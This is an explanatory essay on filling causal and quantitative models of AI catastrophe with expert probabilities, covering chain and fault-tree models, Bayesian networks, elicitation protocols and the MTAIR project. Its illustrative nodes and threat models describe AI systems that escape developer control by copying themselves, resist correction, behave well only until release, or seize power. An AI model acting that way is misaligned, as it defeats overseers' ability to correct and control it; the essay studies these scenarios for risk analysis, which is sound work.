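# Expert Judgement in Causal and Quantitative Models of AI Catastrophe

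## What does it mean to fill a risk model with expert judgement?

A risk model describes how some harm could come about, in parts small enough that someone can put a number on each. Engineers have used such models for decades. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, split the catastrophic failure of a reactor into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them into one estimate (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). Over the past decade, a few researchers have tried to do the same for catastrophes that artificial intelligence might cause, from mass-casualty attacks with AI-designed weapons to human extinction.

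An insurer can check a flood model against flood records, but no AI catastrophe has happened, so modellers can't count how often one occurs or compare their estimates with outcomes. Records of near misses are also poor. Tests of AI systems provide only some of the missing information. A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) can show that a system is able to write malicious software, but it doesn't measure how often someone will use that software, against which defences, and with what damage. Modellers therefore rely on the opinions of people who know the subject. Elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining such opinions, usually as probabilities. Filling a model with expert judgement means using those probabilities where a reactor engineer would use measured failure rates.

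Instead of estimating the parts of a model, people in the field often ask directly for p(doom), the probability that AI brings about an existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates from 0% (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of AI) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that no standard method produces these figures. Each person's figure combines their views on how soon powerful systems will arrive, how hard they are to make safe and how well governments will cope.

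Even when researchers give the same p(doom), their agreement is hard to interpret. Suppose two researchers both say 10%. The first is nearly certain that someone will build a dangerous system but fairly confident that the safeguards will hold. The second doubts that anyone will manage to build one, but thinks catastrophe would be very likely if someone did. These two researchers would spend a safety budget on quite different things.

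*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues for numbers at each step partly because they make it easier to find where people disagree. It adds that a forecast of a tenfold rise in damages can be plainly wrong, whereas a forecast of a "significant" rise is hard to prove wrong. However, people tend to trust numbers, especially precise-looking ones, more than their origins warrant. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) favours quantification but gives the same warning, and it does not claim that quantitative estimates are more accurate than qualitative ones.

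### A chain of steps

A node is one event, hypothesis or quantity in a model, such as "a company builds an AI system that can run a cyberattack unaided". An edge is a line or arrow between two nodes, meaning that the probability of one depends on the state of the other. The nodes and edges make up the model's structure, and the numbers that go into that structure are the model's parameters. Modellers have to settle the structure first, and Jackson and colleagues warn that it is difficult to revisit afterwards.

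Most of the parameters are conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. It is written P(B | A), read as "the probability of B given A", and defined as P(A and B) divided by P(A). For example, a burglar is unlikely to get into a particular house tonight, but he is likely to get in given that he has come and the door is open.

The simplest model of a catastrophe is a chain of conditional premises. Here is one with invented numbers:

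- A: by 2050 someone builds an AI system capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The expert says 0.6.
- B: the system has goals that its makers did not intend. Given A, the expert says 0.3.
- C: the controls around the system are too weak to stop it. Given A and B, the expert says 0.2.

In this toy model a catastrophe happens if all three are true. The chain rule of probability gives the total:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) = 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036

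Multiplying the three probabilities gives 3.6%. The multiplication rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds regardless of any facts about the world. All the assumptions about AI are in the choice of the three nodes and in the three numbers. If an expert halves any one of the numbers, the result also halves.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI is a similar chain of six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. Murray and colleagues quote a shorter chain from another framework, in which the probability of a harmful scenario is the product of three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do.

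### Several routes to the same outcome

A fault tree can describe several routes to a bad outcome, whereas a chain describes only one. The modeller starts with the outcome, which engineers call the top event, and works backwards through its causes, joining them with logic gates. An AND gate requires every cause to be present, while an OR gate requires at least one. If two independent causes have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, an AND gate gives 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and an OR gate gives 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28.

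Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a tree of this kind for an AI far more intelligent than people. The top event is a major global catastrophe, and the AND gate beneath it requires both that the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity and that its actions are unsafe. For the advantage, it must be possible for an AI to improve itself up to that level, someone must build the "seed" AI that starts the process, and containment must fail. For the unsafe actions, human attempts to give the AI safe goals must fail, the AI must not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it.

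Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities in their diagram. They thought many of the parameters were so uncertain that estimating them rigorously would take much more research, and they offered the diagram as a foundation for that work. It is an example of a structure without parameter values, and it is already of some use because each of the six conditions is a place where somebody could intervene.

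A fault tree includes only the branches someone has drawn, so leaving out a route to catastrophe has the same effect on the total as giving it a probability of zero. According to Jackson and colleagues, this is one reason many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on the risk.

### Causes in common

The third kind of model is a Bayesian network, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each node has a table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. An influence diagram adds decision nodes to a Bayesian network for things someone can choose, such as whether to set up a review board for risky research. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to judge when AI has made cybercrime intolerably risky, with phishing as its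 case study. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project used similar diagrams to map the wider debate about AI catastrophe. The tables grow quickly with the number of incoming arrows. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no nodes pointing to it needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024, which is too many to ask an expert for.

The extra work lets a model treat common causes properly. For example, the toy chain could have a fourth node for whether the developers are in a race with each other. In this example, the race has a probability of 0.5. It doesn't affect A, but it affects B and C, because developers in a hurry do less to check a system's goals and also build weaker controls.

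| | Unintended goals (B) | Weak controls (C) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| No race | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.09 |

The averages for B and C are still 0.3 and 0.2, so an expert who considered each node on its own would see no reason to change either answer. But the probability of both together is now 0.09 instead of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which raises the total risk by half, from 3.6% to 0.6 × 0.09 = 5.4%.

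The chain rule still holds, but it requires the probability of C given A and B, which in the new model is 0.3, not 0.2. If the system has unintended goals, that is evidence of a race (the odds are now five to one), and in a race the controls are usually weak. The product 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 is again 0.054. The mistake would be to ask the expert "how likely is it that the controls are too weak?" and use the answer as the probability that they are too weak given that the goals have already gone wrong.

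A common cause can also lower the total. Suppose the extra node is erratic behaviour in early versions of the system, which makes unintended goals likelier but also frightens the operators into building stronger controls. Swapping only the table's two entries for weak controls, so that 0.05 goes with the bad case, leaves the averages at 0.3 and 0.2 but reduces the total to 1.8%.

Most current models treat their parameters as independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, because the capabilities of AI systems tend to rise together. A system that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at helping it escape detection. But every link added to a model requires new numbers that somebody has to guess, and the number of pairs that might be correlated grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to forty-five with ten. Workshop participants doubted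 that the extra complexity was worth it given how limited the evidence is now.

Experts can also give a range or a distribution for each parameter when a single number would overstate what they know. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value for each parameter from its distribution, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the totals is an estimate of the uncertainty in the final answer, given the uncertainty in the parameters.

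### Asking for the outcome directly

A large recent survey instead asked experts about outcomes without using a causal model. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts for a Delphi study of 24 AI risks. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's answers and may revise their own. For each risk within their expertise, participants spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took new measures against them. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion US dollars in losses. Saeri, Graham and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have pictured different causal pathways to the same level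 of harm. They also did not ask for the probability that at least one of the catastrophes occurs.

That design was reasonable for ranking 24 risks, and more detailed questions would have exhausted the participants. But it limits what we can learn from their disagreements. Experts differed most over how much weight to put on the catastrophic end of the scale. If one expert puts 5 points there for AI-enabled weapons and another puts 40, the second may expect more attackers, weaker defences, or more deaths per attack. Participants also wrote down their reasons, but the scale didn't let them give a separate number for each of these factors.

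### Three kinds of disagreement

With a model on the table one can at least ask what sort of disagreement it is.

Sometimes two experts give different numbers because they read the question differently. This happens easily in a field with such loose vocabulary. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds writers using "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as if they were synonyms. In their tree, Barrett and Baum assume that losing control of its destiny to an AI is not in itself a catastrophe for humanity. A reader who thinks it is would give the tree's top event a higher probability, even if they shared all of Barrett and Baum's expectations about what will happen.

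In a parametric disagreement, people accept the same structure and interpret it the same way but assign different numbers. In the toy chain, one expert might put the probability of unintended goals (node B) at 0.3 and another at 0.03. If their other estimates match, their totals are 3.6% and 0.36%, and both can see that the whole gap comes from node B. Evidence about how AI systems acquire goals could narrow the gap.

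Structural disagreement is about which nodes belong in the model, or how they connect. If someone thinks an AI could cause a catastrophe without first improving itself to superintelligence, no number in Barrett and Baum's tree will capture their view, because the tree leaves out that route. The disagreement is harder to see in the race example. One expert thinks a race would weaken both the goals and the controls, and another thinks the two are unrelated. Asked about each node separately, both say 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The first expert's total should be 5.4% and the second's 3.6%, but a questionnaire that took the nodes one at a time, without stating the conditions, would record complete agreement.

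## How is the probability for one node obtained from an expert?

In the toy chain, node C was "the controls around the system are too weak to stop it", and the expert gave it a probability of 0.2. That wording is too vague for a real elicitation, because two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether the controls were too weak. The modeller has to rewrite the node until an informed outsider could say afterwards whether it happened. The modeller might write, "Within twelve months of the system's release, a copy of it is running on computers outside the developer's control, without the developer's permission, and the developer fails to shut down every such copy within a week."

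The phrase about permission is needed because some companies publish their models for anyone to run. However, the new wording is narrower than the old one. A system could do enormous damage from inside its developer's data centre without copying itself anywhere, and the answer would still be no. The modeller can add a node for that route or deliberately leave it out.

C is conditional on A and B, so the question must state both as exactly as it states C. The expert must assume that someone has built a system with the abilities listed in the question, and that the system pursues a goal its developer did not intend.

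Careful wording does not prevent every problem with a question. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked participants 14 questions about the near future of the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish a survey would find on a particular reef. The agencies that collect the data had reviewed the questions for clarity, but two were still ambiguous, which seems to have scattered the answers widely. The correct answer to another question, about stranded turtles, was never established because the reporting methods changed during the study.

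### From the briefing to the second estimate

The organisers next choose and prepare the experts. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, recommends four to eight people who will listen to each other, and advises against inviting anyone who would naturally defer to another member of the group. In the Sheffield framework (SHELF), which he helped to develop, the organisers also put the relevant evidence into a dossier. People tend to judge by whatever comes to mind most easily, often recent work or their own, and the dossier reminds them of evidence they might otherwise overlook. The experts then practise on a trial question. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried an elicitation by email with written instructions, the answers showed that experts had either not read or not understood the instructions.

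Each expert then writes down an estimate in private, because any number they see beforehand can act as an anchor and pull their answer towards it. O'Hagan tested this on people taking his courses by asking for the probability that the 2011 census had found more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had found more than 2 million. About 90 people answered in each order, and those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both questions. Mentioning somebody's p(doom) in a questionnaire before asking for the expert's own could have the same effect.

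An expert should give a range along with the estimate. For a yes-or-no event, experts using the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) give the lowest plausible probability, the highest plausible probability and then a best estimate. The bounds come first so that the expert considers the evidence on both sides before choosing a best estimate. For node C, an expert might give 0.05, 0.5 and 0.2. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes using the protocol to estimate the probability that a social science claim would hold up if someone repeated the study.

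The meaning of those bounds is less clear. If the event belonged to a long series, such as failures of one type of pump, they could be limits on how often it happens. But the controls on a particular future AI system will hold or fail only once, so no observation could show that 0.05 was the wrong lower bound. The range is then mainly an aid to thinking. A modeller who uses it as a probability distribution in a Monte Carlo simulation adds an interpretation that the expert may not share.

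Attaching a confidence level such as 95% to a range may not help much either. O'Hagan asked one group to imagine driving a taxi to Heathrow and to name one journey time they were 95% confident of staying under and another they were "almost sure" of staying under. The average answer was about 90 minutes, whichever question came first. He notes that this was a single small sample.

Experts also write down their reasons, which the facilitator passes round with everyone's estimates. In the starfish question, one participant had mistakenly entered 60 starfish per two-minute tow of the survey boat and corrected it to 0.6. Another had the reef's location wrong and lowered their best guess to 4. Both revised estimates were still above the eventual count of 0.14, but the exchange had removed two errors unrelated to the experts' knowledge of starfish. After the discussion the experts answered again,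 and 45 of the 58 people who stayed for this second round changed at least one estimate.

Finally, the organisers record the definition, evidence, estimates and arguments, usually without attaching names. Part of this record is missing from a SHELF workshop that O'Hagan ran in 2014 for a British government project on how common long-term illness would be among people aged 85 and over in 2035. The five experts agreed on a probability of 0.2 that the rate would rise by more than 4%, although only one of them had privately given less than 0.25. Nobody wrote down their reasons for this, and O'Hagan concedes that a reader will rightly wonder whether the figure is defensible.

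### How the protocols differ

SHELF, IDEA and risk analyst Roger Cooke's classical model differ mainly in how much they let experts interact and how they combine the experts' answers.

| | SHELF | Classical model | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private estimate of a quantity | Plausible range, then median and quartiles | Usually 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | Lowest, highest and best estimate, then confidence in the range |
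| Contact between experts | Open discussion with a facilitator | None about their answers | Anonymous estimates, then discussion |
| Second estimate | Agreed by the group | None | Private |
| Final answer | Belief of an imagined impartial observer | Average weighted by test performance | Average, often with equal weights |

Experts rarely end a meeting in full agreement. To avoid a false consensus, the facilitator in SHELF asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after seeing their private estimates and hearing their arguments. O'Hagan reports that his groups have always agreed on an answer. The method depends heavily on the facilitator, who has to notice when a confident speaker is dominating or when the group claims more certainty than its members' private estimates support.

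IDEA keeps the discussion but lets experts continue to disagree, because the second estimate is private and a formula combines the estimates. In the reef study, the pooled answers almost always did better than individual ones. Hemming has since extended the protocol to include Cooke's performance weights.

The classical model tests experts by asking each of them calibration questions alongside the question of interest. These come from the same field, and the analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. Cooke's first score, statistical accuracy, is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly as this one did. For example, if an expert gives 90% ranges for ten quantities, about one true value should fall outside its range. The chance of seven or more falling outside is about nine in a million, so an expert with that result would get almost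 no weight. The second score, information, rewards answers that concentrate probability on fewer values, because anyone can capture the true value by giving a very wide range.

Each expert's weight is proportional to their accuracy score multiplied by their information score, except that experts below a threshold of accuracy get zero weight. Suppose one expert scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for information, and another scores 0.05 and 2. The products are 0.5 and 0.1, so the first expert's answer counts five times as much. If the first expert gave a node a probability of 0.1 and the second gave it 0.4, the weighted average would be 0.15, compared with 0.25 if both had equal weight.

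Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested whether performance weights help. They used 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. They set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and scored the combined answers on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would have a probability of about 0.001.

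That is decent evidence, though Cooke is testing his own method. Performance weighting did better because its combinations were about twice as informative as the equal-weight ones, but they were somewhat less statistically accurate. Its advantage also varied a good deal between studies, and in one it scored less than half as well as equal weighting. O'Hagan points out that such tests predict some calibration questions from others and never test the panels' answers on the quantities they were convened to estimate.

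There is still a strong case for testing experts in some way. In their 2018 article *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts in these 33 applications were statistically accurate. No comparable experiment shows which of the three protocols is best. According to O'Hagan, such an experiment would need many real experts, randomly assigned to different protocols, answering questions in their own field with answers that could be checked later.

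### Imagining the condition

Nodes in a causal model are harder for an expert to judge than free-standing questions, because most of them are conditional. Suppose an expert gives B, the unintended goals, a probability of only 0.03. To estimate C, weak controls, she has to imagine that B has happened. She may find the whole scenario so implausible that she says 0.05 for C, when on reflection she would think weak controls quite likely in that world and say 0.2. Her answer counts her doubt about B twice, which makes her overall probability a quarter of what it should be.

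The expert also has to consider how the condition came about, because whatever produced the unintended goals may have weakened the controls too, as in the race example. A facilitator can ask her to describe a plausible way the condition could arise before she gives a number.

O'Hagan considers conditional judgements noticeably harder than judgements about one quantity, and says there is essentially no research on which form of question experts answer most reliably. A facilitator can still check that the answers are consistent. Suppose another expert, assuming A is true, gives B a probability of 0.3, and C a probability of 0.3 if B is true and 0.1 if B is false. The overall probability of C must then be 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.16. If he has already said 0.2 for C overall, at least one of his four numbers has to change.

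### Thirty-two questions or five

In a Bayesian network, the expert has to give a probability for every combination of values of a node's parents, the nodes that point to it. A node with n yes-or-no parents needs 2ⁿ probabilities, so one with five parents needs 2⁵ = 32. O'Hagan's workshop produced three probability distributions in a day, and at that pace a five-parent node would take more than ten working days.

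Modellers often have no data. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (2025) cites a review of networks that model ecosystem services, in which 13 of the 44 models with a stated source relied on expert judgement without learning from data.

One common shortcut is the noisy-OR assumption. It treats each parent as a separate possible cause, which brings about the event with some probability of its own whenever it is present, independently of the others. The event fails to happen only if every cause that is present fails to produce it. If those causes have strengths p₁, p₂ and so on, then:

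P(event) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Suppose node C has five causes, with these strengths:

- an employee who helps the system: 0.3
- a flaw in the developer's software: 0.2
- a monitoring team that is too small: 0.1
- a safeguard that someone switched off to save money: 0.1
- a careless business partner with access: 0.05

The expert gives these five numbers, and the formula fills in all 32 entries. With only the employee and the flaw present, the probability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, and with all five causes present it is about 0.57. Modellers often add a sixth number, the "leak", to account for unlisted causes. Without it, the probability would be zero whenever all five causes are absent.

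This shortcut is valid only if the causes act independently. For the flaw and the small monitoring team together, the formula gives a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. But a full team might catch almost anyone who exploited the flaw, in which case combining the flaw with a small team could be far more dangerous than their separate effects suggest. Noisy-OR also can't represent a parent that makes the event less likely, such as the early erratic behaviour that frightened operators into building stronger controls.

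Another way to save effort is to take more care over the numbers that most affect the result. The European Food Safety Authority's guidance, as O'Hagan describes it, starts with a quick best guess and a likely range for every quantity. Analysts then vary each quantity within its range to see how much the model's output changes, and run a full elicitation only for those that change it substantially. This seems sensible for a catastrophe model, provided the quick ranges are wide enough.

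### Calibration without precedents

Experts can still follow most of the procedure when the subject is AI catastrophe. They can agree on a definition, work in private, explain their answers and revise them. The dossier will be thin because it has to describe systems that may not exist yet. The calibration step fails because nobody has a set of past cases in which an AI system with unintended goals did or did not escape its developer.

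Some questions about AI have answers that can be checked, such as how a new model will score on a benchmark next year. An expert who does well on them has shown some knowledge of the field, but it is unclear whether that skill carries over to a conditional event decades away, and no result is likely to settle this in time. Small probabilities are even harder to check. Even with 100 comparable events, an expert who rightly said 1% for each would see none of them happen about 37% of the time, and one who rightly said 3% would see none about 5% of the time. Checking yes-or-no probabilities properly can take hundreds of questions per expert.

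Modellers can skip the test and rely on the other steps, as SHELF does. IDEA also works without it. In *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, 33 participants used IDEA on a topic that included AI, but they scored emerging issues and did not give probabilities for events.

A second option is to choose people for their record on other subjects. In a tournament run for the US intelligence agencies, Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project chose "superforecasters" by their accuracy on current events. In Colson and Cooke's terms, this gave the other 98% of participants a weight of zero. But most of the tournament's questions had answers within about a year, so the record is little direct evidence of how accurately superforecasters can predict events in 2050.

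Where possible, O'Hagan prefers to redefine the quantities so that data can supply some of them. His workshop needed the number of long-term illnesses among the very old in 2035. He broke this into the rate in 2012, the size of the future population and the percentage change in the rate, so the experts had to judge only the percentage change. Similarly, a model of AI-enabled cybercrime could take the present number of attacks from records. Less of the model would then depend on untested judgement, though a node like C still would.

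Reciprocal scoring grades forecasters on how closely they predict the median forecast of another skilled group, instead of comparing their forecasts with the unknown outcome. Organisers can therefore calculate scores immediately, even for a question about human extinction. However, a forecaster who believes the other group is mistaken will score best by predicting that group's median rather than giving their own estimate.

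## What did the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project build, and what did it ask experts?

SHELF, IDEA and the classical model all start from predefined questions. In the debate about AI catastrophe, people disagreed about which questions to ask and how they fitted together. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) tried to build a model that could represent those disagreements. Its team produced a large model structure and a careful plan for asking experts about it, but there appears to be no published record of them carrying out the plan with anyone outside the project.

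### A map of disagreements

The project grew out of a diagram in Cottier and Shah's *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (August 2019), which mapped the contested claims behind different arguments for worrying about AI. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what its overseer intends. One box in the diagram covered whether the first AI with human-level ability in every area would act like a single agent pursuing a goal. Others covered whether many specialised systems would outperform one integrated system, and whether AI capabilities would jump suddenly.

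Questions like these are cruxes, meaning that a different answer would change someone's view of the main question. Someone who expects gradual progress can plan to fix problems as they appear, while someone who expects a sudden jump expects few chances to learn from mistakes and will want near proof that a system is safe before anyone switches it on.

The diagram contained no probabilities. Its arrows stood for evidence or loose relations, and Cottier and Shah warned readers not to treat them as logical implications. They left out premises that people in AI safety already accepted, and chose ideas that they found plausible and that concerned AI systems working against humans. One reader pointed out that this excluded deliberate misuse of AI, AI's effect on other dangers such as nuclear war, and whether AI researchers will be careful by default.

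Another reader thought one of the arrows should point to a different box. The reply was that the suggested link might make sense but was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". Leaving out a weak arrow does little harm in a drawing, but in a numerical model it means assuming that one variable gives no further information about the other.

### From the diagram to a model

MTAIR began under the title "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?", with a year of funding from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led it, and Cottier joined them. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Manheim, 2021) introduced a series of eight posts presenting a preliminary version of the model. A summary report followed in June 2022. The team wanted to map the hypotheses first and then add experts' numbers, so that the model could estimate,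 for example, how much a particular line of safety research would reduce the risk.

Most of the model concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The team defined this as machines that, alone or together, can do almost all the economically relevant information work that people do, or can quickly learn to do it. The main modules are:

| Module | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Analogies and general priors | What evolution, the brain, human culture and the history of AI suggest about how hard it is to improve intelligence |
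| Hardware and paths to HLMI | When HLMI arrives and by which technical route |
| Takeoff and discontinuity | How suddenly HLMI appears and how fast progress is afterwards |
| Learned optimisation | Whether training produces systems with goals of their own |
| Safety agendas | Whether particular research programmes succeed |
| Failure modes | Which routes lead to a point of no return |

The team sketched how to fill some of the nodes. To estimate when HLMI would arrive, it combined a detailed model of seven technical routes with cruder methods, one of which treats HLMI as an ambitious scientific project and looks at how often such projects succeed. The team's example used three: nuclear energy (about 8 years of serious work), a cure for cancer (50 years, without success) and the internet (30 years). That makes two successes in 88 years of work, or about 2.3% a year. But a project that has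 gone a long time without success is probably a hard one, so the chance of success in a given year should fall:

P = 1 / (Y + m)

Y is the number of years of failed attempts so far. The team set m so that a new project would have an even chance of success within 1/0.023, or about 44 years, which makes m about 44. AI research arguably began in earnest in 1956, so in 2022 Y was 66 and P was 1/110, or 0.9%.

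The team offered this only as an illustration and called the example dubious. It also compared HLMI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which gave about 0.3% for the same year. The threefold gap comes from the choice of comparison, so someone still has to judge which comparison is right.

### From the human brain to a catastrophe

One path through the model begins with the claim that the neocortex (the brain's outer layer) has much the same architecture throughout. If it does, intelligence may rest on a fairly simple algorithm repeated many times, and AI developers who found a similar one could improve their systems quickly by scaling it up. The team cited an experiment on ferrets as evidence for the claim. Researchers redirected signals from the ferrets' eyes to a part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the neurons there learned to process vision. One piece of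 evidence against the claim is that regions with particular functions sit in the same places in different people.

This claim feeds a node for how hard it is to improve intelligence further around the level of HLMI. The team connected the two with a naive Bayes classifier, which separates the probability that a claim is true from its relevance to AI. For example, with invented numbers, a neuroscientist might put the probability that the neocortex is uniform at 0.7. An AI researcher might expect a uniform neocortex with probability 0.6 if improvements are easy and 0.4 if they are hard. Starting from even odds, learning that the neocortex is uniform would raise the probability of easy improvements to 0.6, and learning that it isn't would lower it to 0.4. Weighting these two results by the neuroscientist's estimate gives a probability of easy improvements of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.

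This division of labour is sensible because the neuroscientist does not need an opinion about AI. The weakness is that the classifier treats each analogy as separate evidence. The model includes both an argument from a uniform neocortex and an argument that the brain's design must be simple because the human genome is small. These overlap, so counting both in full would overstate the evidence.

Easy improvements make a fast takeoff more likely. *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* (Cottier, Eth and Martin, 2021) describes how fast progress leaves people less time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour. Correction is also harder if the system resists it or behaves well only until its developers release it. The node for misaligned HLMI requires that HLMI arrives, that nobody has aligned it beforehand, and that nobody manages to correct its course afterwards.

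On this path, catastrophe also requires the leading project to gain a decisive strategic advantage, or enough power to neutralise any opposition. Cottier, Eth and Martin modelled one peaceful way to gain it, by outgrowing everyone else. Suppose a project accounts for 1% of the world economy when it builds HLMI, then doubles in size every two months while the rest of the world stands still. It would pass half of the world economy after about 13 months, so a lead of 18 months over its nearest rival would be enough to get there first. They treated this as an upper limit on the advantage a project needs, since people have taken over countries by political manipulation while controlling far less than half of the economy.

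The last node on the path is an AND gate, which requires the leading project both to gain this advantage and to be misaligned. Takeoff speed affects both conditions, because fast progress makes errors harder to correct and widens the gap between the leader and its rivals. Takeoff speed is therefore a common cause, like the race between developers in the toy chain, and treating the two conditions as independent would understate the risk.

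The model also has three routes to disaster in which no single project takes over. In one, many AI systems pursue slightly wrong goals and gradually steer civilisation off course. In another, systems that seek influence jointly take power from humans. In the third, the systems do what their owners want, but competition between the owners destroys most of what people value. Cottier, Eth and Martin admitted that this part of the model was too binary. It left out both the possibility of recovering from a temporary loss of control and worlds in which only some HLMI systems are aligned.

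### How the software holds the model

The team built the model in Analytica, a commercial program for decision models. An oval usually represents a hypothesis or a quantity, and a rectangle with a bold outline is a module containing its own nodes. Small squares mark AND, OR and NOT gates. An arrow means that information about the first node should change your estimate of the second, whether or not one causes the other. For example, learning about the human neocortex may change your estimate of how hard it is for an AI to improve quickly, even though the neocortex will not cause that improvement.

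Once the nodes have numbers, Analytica can run the Monte Carlo simulation. The team wanted users to be able to choose estimates from a subset of the experts, a weighted average of all the experts' estimates, or their own estimates.

The team used Analytica instead of a large Bayesian network, mainly because a Bayesian network's probability tables take so much work to elicit. Analytica lets a node hold a continuous quantity or a formula, and can keep separate values for people with different views. But it is much worse for inferring causes from observations. When you enter an observation in a Bayesian network, the software revises the probability of every possible cause, whereas modellers using Analytica have to build each such inference themselves.

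The arrows also can't form a loop, so the 2021 model left out some plausible feedback, such as early AI boosting the economy and so funding more computing power.

### The plan for asking experts

When everyone accepts a model's structure, experts can start by estimating its parameters. The MTAIR team thought this was premature for AI risk, where the structure was itself disputed. Five years later, Jackson and colleagues still listed disputes over both structure and parameters as a key challenge.

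The team therefore worked on shared concepts before numerical estimates. Asking when HLMI will arrive is of little use if respondents mean different things by the term, or if some of them reject the concept altogether. At this stage, the team wanted to understand the experts' disagreements, not to find a "correct" answer.

The team wanted to separate fundamental disagreements from differences over quantities. In its example of a quantitative difference, one person is 50% confident that superintelligence will arrive by 2030, and another is 90% confident that it won't arrive before 2050. Its example of a fundamental disagreement contrasted three claims: that AI will be aligned by default, that at least some possible AI minds are misaligned, and that vanishingly few possible AIs are aligned. But the second claim is compatible with either of the others, and the third is partly a claim about a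 proportion, so the wording needed more work before anyone could call the disagreement fundamental.

The team planned to represent both kinds of disagreement as probabilities in a later numerical stage. Experts would give either a best estimate and their confidence in it, or a full distribution. The team considered several mathematical ways to record that confidence and provisionally chose a distribution over the probability itself, because it was simple and suited to making decisions.

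An expert's answer could also change the model's structure. For example, an expert asked about future computer hardware might say that progress depends on whether early AI speeds up economic growth. The modeller could then add an arrow from growth to hardware. This is a good reason to interview experts instead of sending them a form. However, better hardware would in turn speed up AI, creating a feedback loop of the kind the 2021 model could not handle well.

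Finally, the team listed reasons to put less confidence in any output, whatever numbers the experts gave:

- Long-range forecasting may be unreliable in general.
- Expert elicitation, including the team's own, may be unreliable.
- The structure of the model may be wrong.
- The team may have compared AI with the wrong class of past events.
- Cognitive biases may have affected the answers.
- Something nobody has thought of may matter.

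The plan had no formula for this discount. A modeller who distrusts an output of 4% could widen the range around it or average it with an estimate from another method. Widening the range might leave the central estimate at 4%, while averaging could move it a long way in either direction.

### Sorting cards

In the first stage, the team mainly used pile sorting, which it adapted from sociology and anthropology. Each participant receives a set of movable cards, each with a term related to AI or AI safety. The team asks them to group the cards in a way that seems useful for understanding the terms, and to talk about their reasons and doubts as they go. They can write a new card if an important term is missing.

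The facilitator asks what a term means to the participant, why two cards belong together, how one group relates to another, and whether other people would agree. Terms often fit into more than one group, and the participant then puts a copy of the card in each. At the end, the team has the final board arrangement and its own notes on the main questions and uncertainties. The team planned to compare these across experts to find where their conceptual models differed.

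This could help with a word like "alignment", which Cottier and Shah used in two senses in their diagram, for a system that reliably does what its overseer intends and for one that merely tries to. One expert might put the "alignment" card next to "reliability" and another next to "motives". If they later gave different probabilities that an AI would be aligned, the facilitator would have reason to check whether they meant the same thing.

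A pile of cards shows that someone thinks certain terms belong together, but a model must also specify which propositions should change the probability of which others, and by how much. Most of that information would have to come from the interview, and the team had not worked out how to present the results except through long qualitative discussion. Existing methods for analysing card sorts typically suit clearer questions and simpler groupings.

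The team was also unsure whom to ask. People in AI safety were the natural experts on the field's disputed definitions, while some other nodes needed input from machine learning researchers, cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists. If experts were asked whether "mesa-optimizers" (roughly, trained systems that pursue goals of their own) will emerge, the answers could come mostly from people already worried about them, because others may not know the term well enough to answer.

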